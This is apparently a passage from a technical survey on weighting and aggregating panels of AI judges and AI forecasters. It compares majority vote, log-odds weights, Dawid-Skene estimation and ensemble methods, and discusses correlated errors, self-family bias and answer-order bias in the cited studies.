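Choosing judges from different companies does not help much. Two models from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for models from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third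 of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

When AI judges share a leaning, their agreement can also hide disagreement among people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared AI judges with three human examiners on Thai bar-exam essays. On the contested answers, one examiner gave marks of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 sided with the more generous pair and only one came close to the strict examiner. A majority vote of the AI judges would have given no sign that the examiners disagreed.

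The best weights also depend on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. In an average of two judges' ratings, the weaker judge should get no positive weight if that correlation exceeds the better judge's typical error divided by the weaker judge's. If their typical errors are 8 and 10 points, for example, the threshold is 0.8. This is one reason a single good judge can beat a panel that includes it.

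### Weighted and unweighted panels on new items

In 2024, Verga and colleagues reported that a panel of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge, and their result helped make such panels popular. More recent studies compare ways of weighting the members.

Li's comparison is among the most informative because it includes log-odds weights and tests every rule out of sample. Li set the weights on a random half of the labelled pairs, scored the rules on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers, with one objectively correct answer in each pair, and RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

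| Rule | JudgeBench, 38 judges | RewardBench, 104 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4 | 90.2 |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | 70.7 | 91.0 |
| Log-odds weights, all judges | 73.9 | 93.6 |
| Log-odds weights, best ten | 78.5 | 95.8 |
| Log-odds weights, best three | 80.3 | 95.7 |

Log-odds weights beat majority vote by about three points on both sets, but selecting judges helps more. On JudgeBench, keeping only the best three judges adds another 6.4 points. Log-odds weighting assumes that judges' errors are independent, so when dozens of mediocre judges make the same mistake, it counts as dozens of separate pieces of evidence.

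Li does not report a plain majority vote among the best three. If their accuracies are similar, though, no one of them can outweigh the other two, so log-odds weights give the same verdicts as a majority vote. The gain in the last row therefore probably comes mostly from selecting the best three rather than from weighting them unequally.

Li nevertheless recommends keeping every judge when the goal is a well-calibrated probability. Li argues that a weak judge's disagreement can signal a difficult item, and that extra information cannot hurt an analyst who knows how to use it. After an additional step to calibrate the ensemble's probabilities, the full JudgeBench panel had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the best three judges.

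Those penalties look too low to be right. Any forecast on the wrong side of 50% receives a penalty of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of forecasts were on the wrong side. Yet the same panel picked the wrong answer in 26% of pairs before calibration, and rescaling its probabilities should not remove nearly all of those errors. Something besides the judges' votes, such as the way the pairs were coded, may have revealed the answers. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

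More flexible rules need more labels. For example, a table that learns a separate answer for every pattern of verdicts has 128 patterns to cover when seven judges each choose between two options. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler rules, including one weight per judge, on four test sets with five label budgets each. The simpler rules had lower squared error in 16 of the 20 cases, and the difference was clear in 11. The table's error fell sharply with more labels only in artificial data where the right answer depended on how six judges' verdicts combined.

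Weighting judges can also improve rankings of models. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) drew small samples of judges and comparisons from a pool of 18 judges. Weighted rankings matched or beat unweighted ones at every sample size, with the largest gains when judges or data were scarce. The study used rankings from the full data as its reference, so the result is mainly evidence that weighting makes rankings more stable.

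### Inferring accuracy without labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate judges' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It then estimates an error table for each judge, showing how often the judge gives each verdict when a different one is correct. It uses these tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who appear reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

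The method assumes that judges' errors are independent given the right answer, so it can treat agreement caused by shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose three of five judges are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time, and the other two are independent and right 80% of the time. The copies always agree, so they decide every majority vote. Starting from those votes, the method estimates that the copies are always right and that the two better judges are often wrong.

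On Kohli's four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method did 1.3 points worse than majority vote on MNLI, 0.8 points better on AlphaNLI and about the same on the other two. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that independence is a poor assumption for AI judges because they share training data, designs and prompts, and it models the links between judges directly. *CARE* (2026) instead models hidden causes that affect many judges at once, such as a bias toward long answers.

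Ahn addresses the shortage of items. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate a table of 25 cells for each judge, or 125 cells for a panel of five, and 50 items give it only 250 ratings to work from. Ahn's method describes each judge with five numbers, one for how closely its ratings track quality and four for the cutoffs between ratings. It also shrinks the influence of uninformative judges toward zero.

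The table shows how well each rule's scores for 50 items matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The first three rows use a deliberately uneven panel of five judges. The last three are averages over 30 panels of five that Ahn drew at random.

| Panel and rule | News summaries | Chat replies | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven panel, plain mean | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.402 |
| Uneven panel, Dawid and Skene | 0.529 | 0.678 | 0.399 |
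| Uneven panel, Ahn's method | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.409 |
| Random panels, plain mean | 0.510 | 0.715 | 0.442 |
| Random panels, Dawid and Skene | 0.501 | 0.703 | 0.423 |
| Random panels, Ahn's method | 0.518 | 0.718 | 0.442 |

On the random panels, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain mean, and Ahn's improved on the mean by at most 0.008. The gains were larger on the uneven panel. An analyst can check how uneven a panel is without labels by calculating how well each judge's ratings agree with the others' and how much that agreement varies between judges. In Ahn's tests, the gain from weighting rose with this variation. But a judge with low agreement is not necessarily bad, because it may be the only one that avoids an error the others share.

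### Ensembles of AI forecasters

AI forecasters can be scored once events resolve. The scores below are squared errors, which are half the Brier penalties given above for human tournaments, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In an early study, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people.

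Averaging repeated runs of one system helps a little. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. The median did about as well as the mean. A supervising AI that searched for information to settle disagreements between the runs lowered the score to 0.1125.

The same report fitted weights to combine the system's forecasts with market prices, leaving out one question at a time. On one set of questions, the weighted combination scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the system's 0.126. On another set, it scored 0.079, worse than the system alone at 0.075. The report included no equal-weight combination for comparison.

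Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested weights more strictly, by fitting them to 160 prediction-market questions and testing them on 94 that resolved later. Fifteen models gave the probabilities without searching the internet. The weighted forecast scored 0.241, 23% lower than the plain mean's 0.313.

The plain mean was easy to beat, since it did worse than always forecasting 50%, and the weighted forecast did only slightly better than that constant forecast. The weighted forecast beat the mean on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from avoiding large errors. It ranked events that happened above those that did not 63% of the time, while the plain mean did no better than chance, so the weights did more than pull forecasts toward 50%.

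Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, which a linear pool does not allow. The size of a model's weight had little to do with its accuracy and more to do with how much its errors differed from those of the other models.

Weights based on old questions can reward a model for remembering outcomes instead of forecasting them, a problem that human panels rarely face. Some models may have learned the answers to Douven's training questions from their own training data. On the later questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place among the 15 models to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from fourteenth to sixth.

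The largest comparison, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), tested 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. With learned weights, 28.1% of pairs matched or beat a third model that was better than either member alone, compared with 6.2% with a simple mean. Going from two models to five brought no consistent improvement.

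Two features of the test favour the learned weights. The weights don't have to sum to one, so weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would lower every forecast by a fifth compared with the simple mean, which would correct forecasts that tend to be too high. Peng and colleagues also split the data at random, so parts of one question can fall into both the training set and the test set. When they combined log-odds instead of probabilities, learning the weights raised the success rate only from 4.6% to 7.5%.

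An accurate model adds little to an ensemble if its predictions repeat those of the other members. Suppose two forecasters each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while a third has an error variance of 1.3 and errors independent of theirs. Averaging the first two gives an expected squared error of 0.95, while averaging one of them with the third gives 0.58. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best when errors are independent, and shows that it can fail when they are correlated.

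Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 forecasting questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but removing it from the best mix reduced accuracy more than removing any other model. However, the researchers chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no margins of error.

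### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can be accurate overall and still favour answers from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with 9,312 judgments from four model families. Each model judged only other models' answers, including those of a relative of a different size. Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because a judge may support its own family more than others simply because that family writes better answers. Judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges did, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 across the four families.

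Unequal weights can magnify this bias. If one of four judges is related to a candidate and gives it a lift of 6.7 points, the candidate's average support rises by about 1.7 points under equal weights, but by 5.7 points if that judge has a weight of 0.85. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise results, relative to a panel that balanced the families.

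*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges of medical answers all ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. A more direct remedy is to give a judge no weight on any comparison that involves a model from its own family. The child-safety test does not appear to do this, since GPT-5.4 is both one of the three judges and one of the models they grade.

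The order of the answers is a larger source of error. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. Because reruns are cheap, an analyst can show the judges every pair in both orders and average the results, although this turns many pairs into ties.

### When the items or the models change

Labelled sets often contain a much higher share of harmful outputs than real use does. Suppose the three independent judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 all flag an output. The probability that it is harmful is 98% if half of all outputs are harmful, as in a balanced test set, but 33% if only 1% are. The judges' accuracies are the same in both cases, so the analyst can keep the weights but has to change the threshold for action.

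If the analyst labels a random sample of real outputs and 1% are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Weights based on overall accuracy would then give a useless judge great influence, so the analyst should measure accuracy separately on harmful and harmless items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this approach to handle changes in the mix of items. It assumes that a judge's error rates for each true label are the same in the labelled set and in use.

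That assumption can fail when the subject changes. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that predicts how reliable each judge will be on each item and picks a jury accordingly, much like item-specific weights in the classical model. Only some of the patterns it learned carried over to new subjects.

A weight fitted to one model version may not suit the next. The analyst can test the new version on the old labelled items within hours, provided the model did not see the answers in training. Labelling recent outputs avoids that risk and reveals changes in the items. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping some labels out of the fitting and using them to choose among the candidate panels and rules. An analyst could use these labels to compare the plain mean, the best single judge, an equally weighted group of the best few judges, and log-odds weights, and keep the plain mean unless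 another rule clearly beats it.
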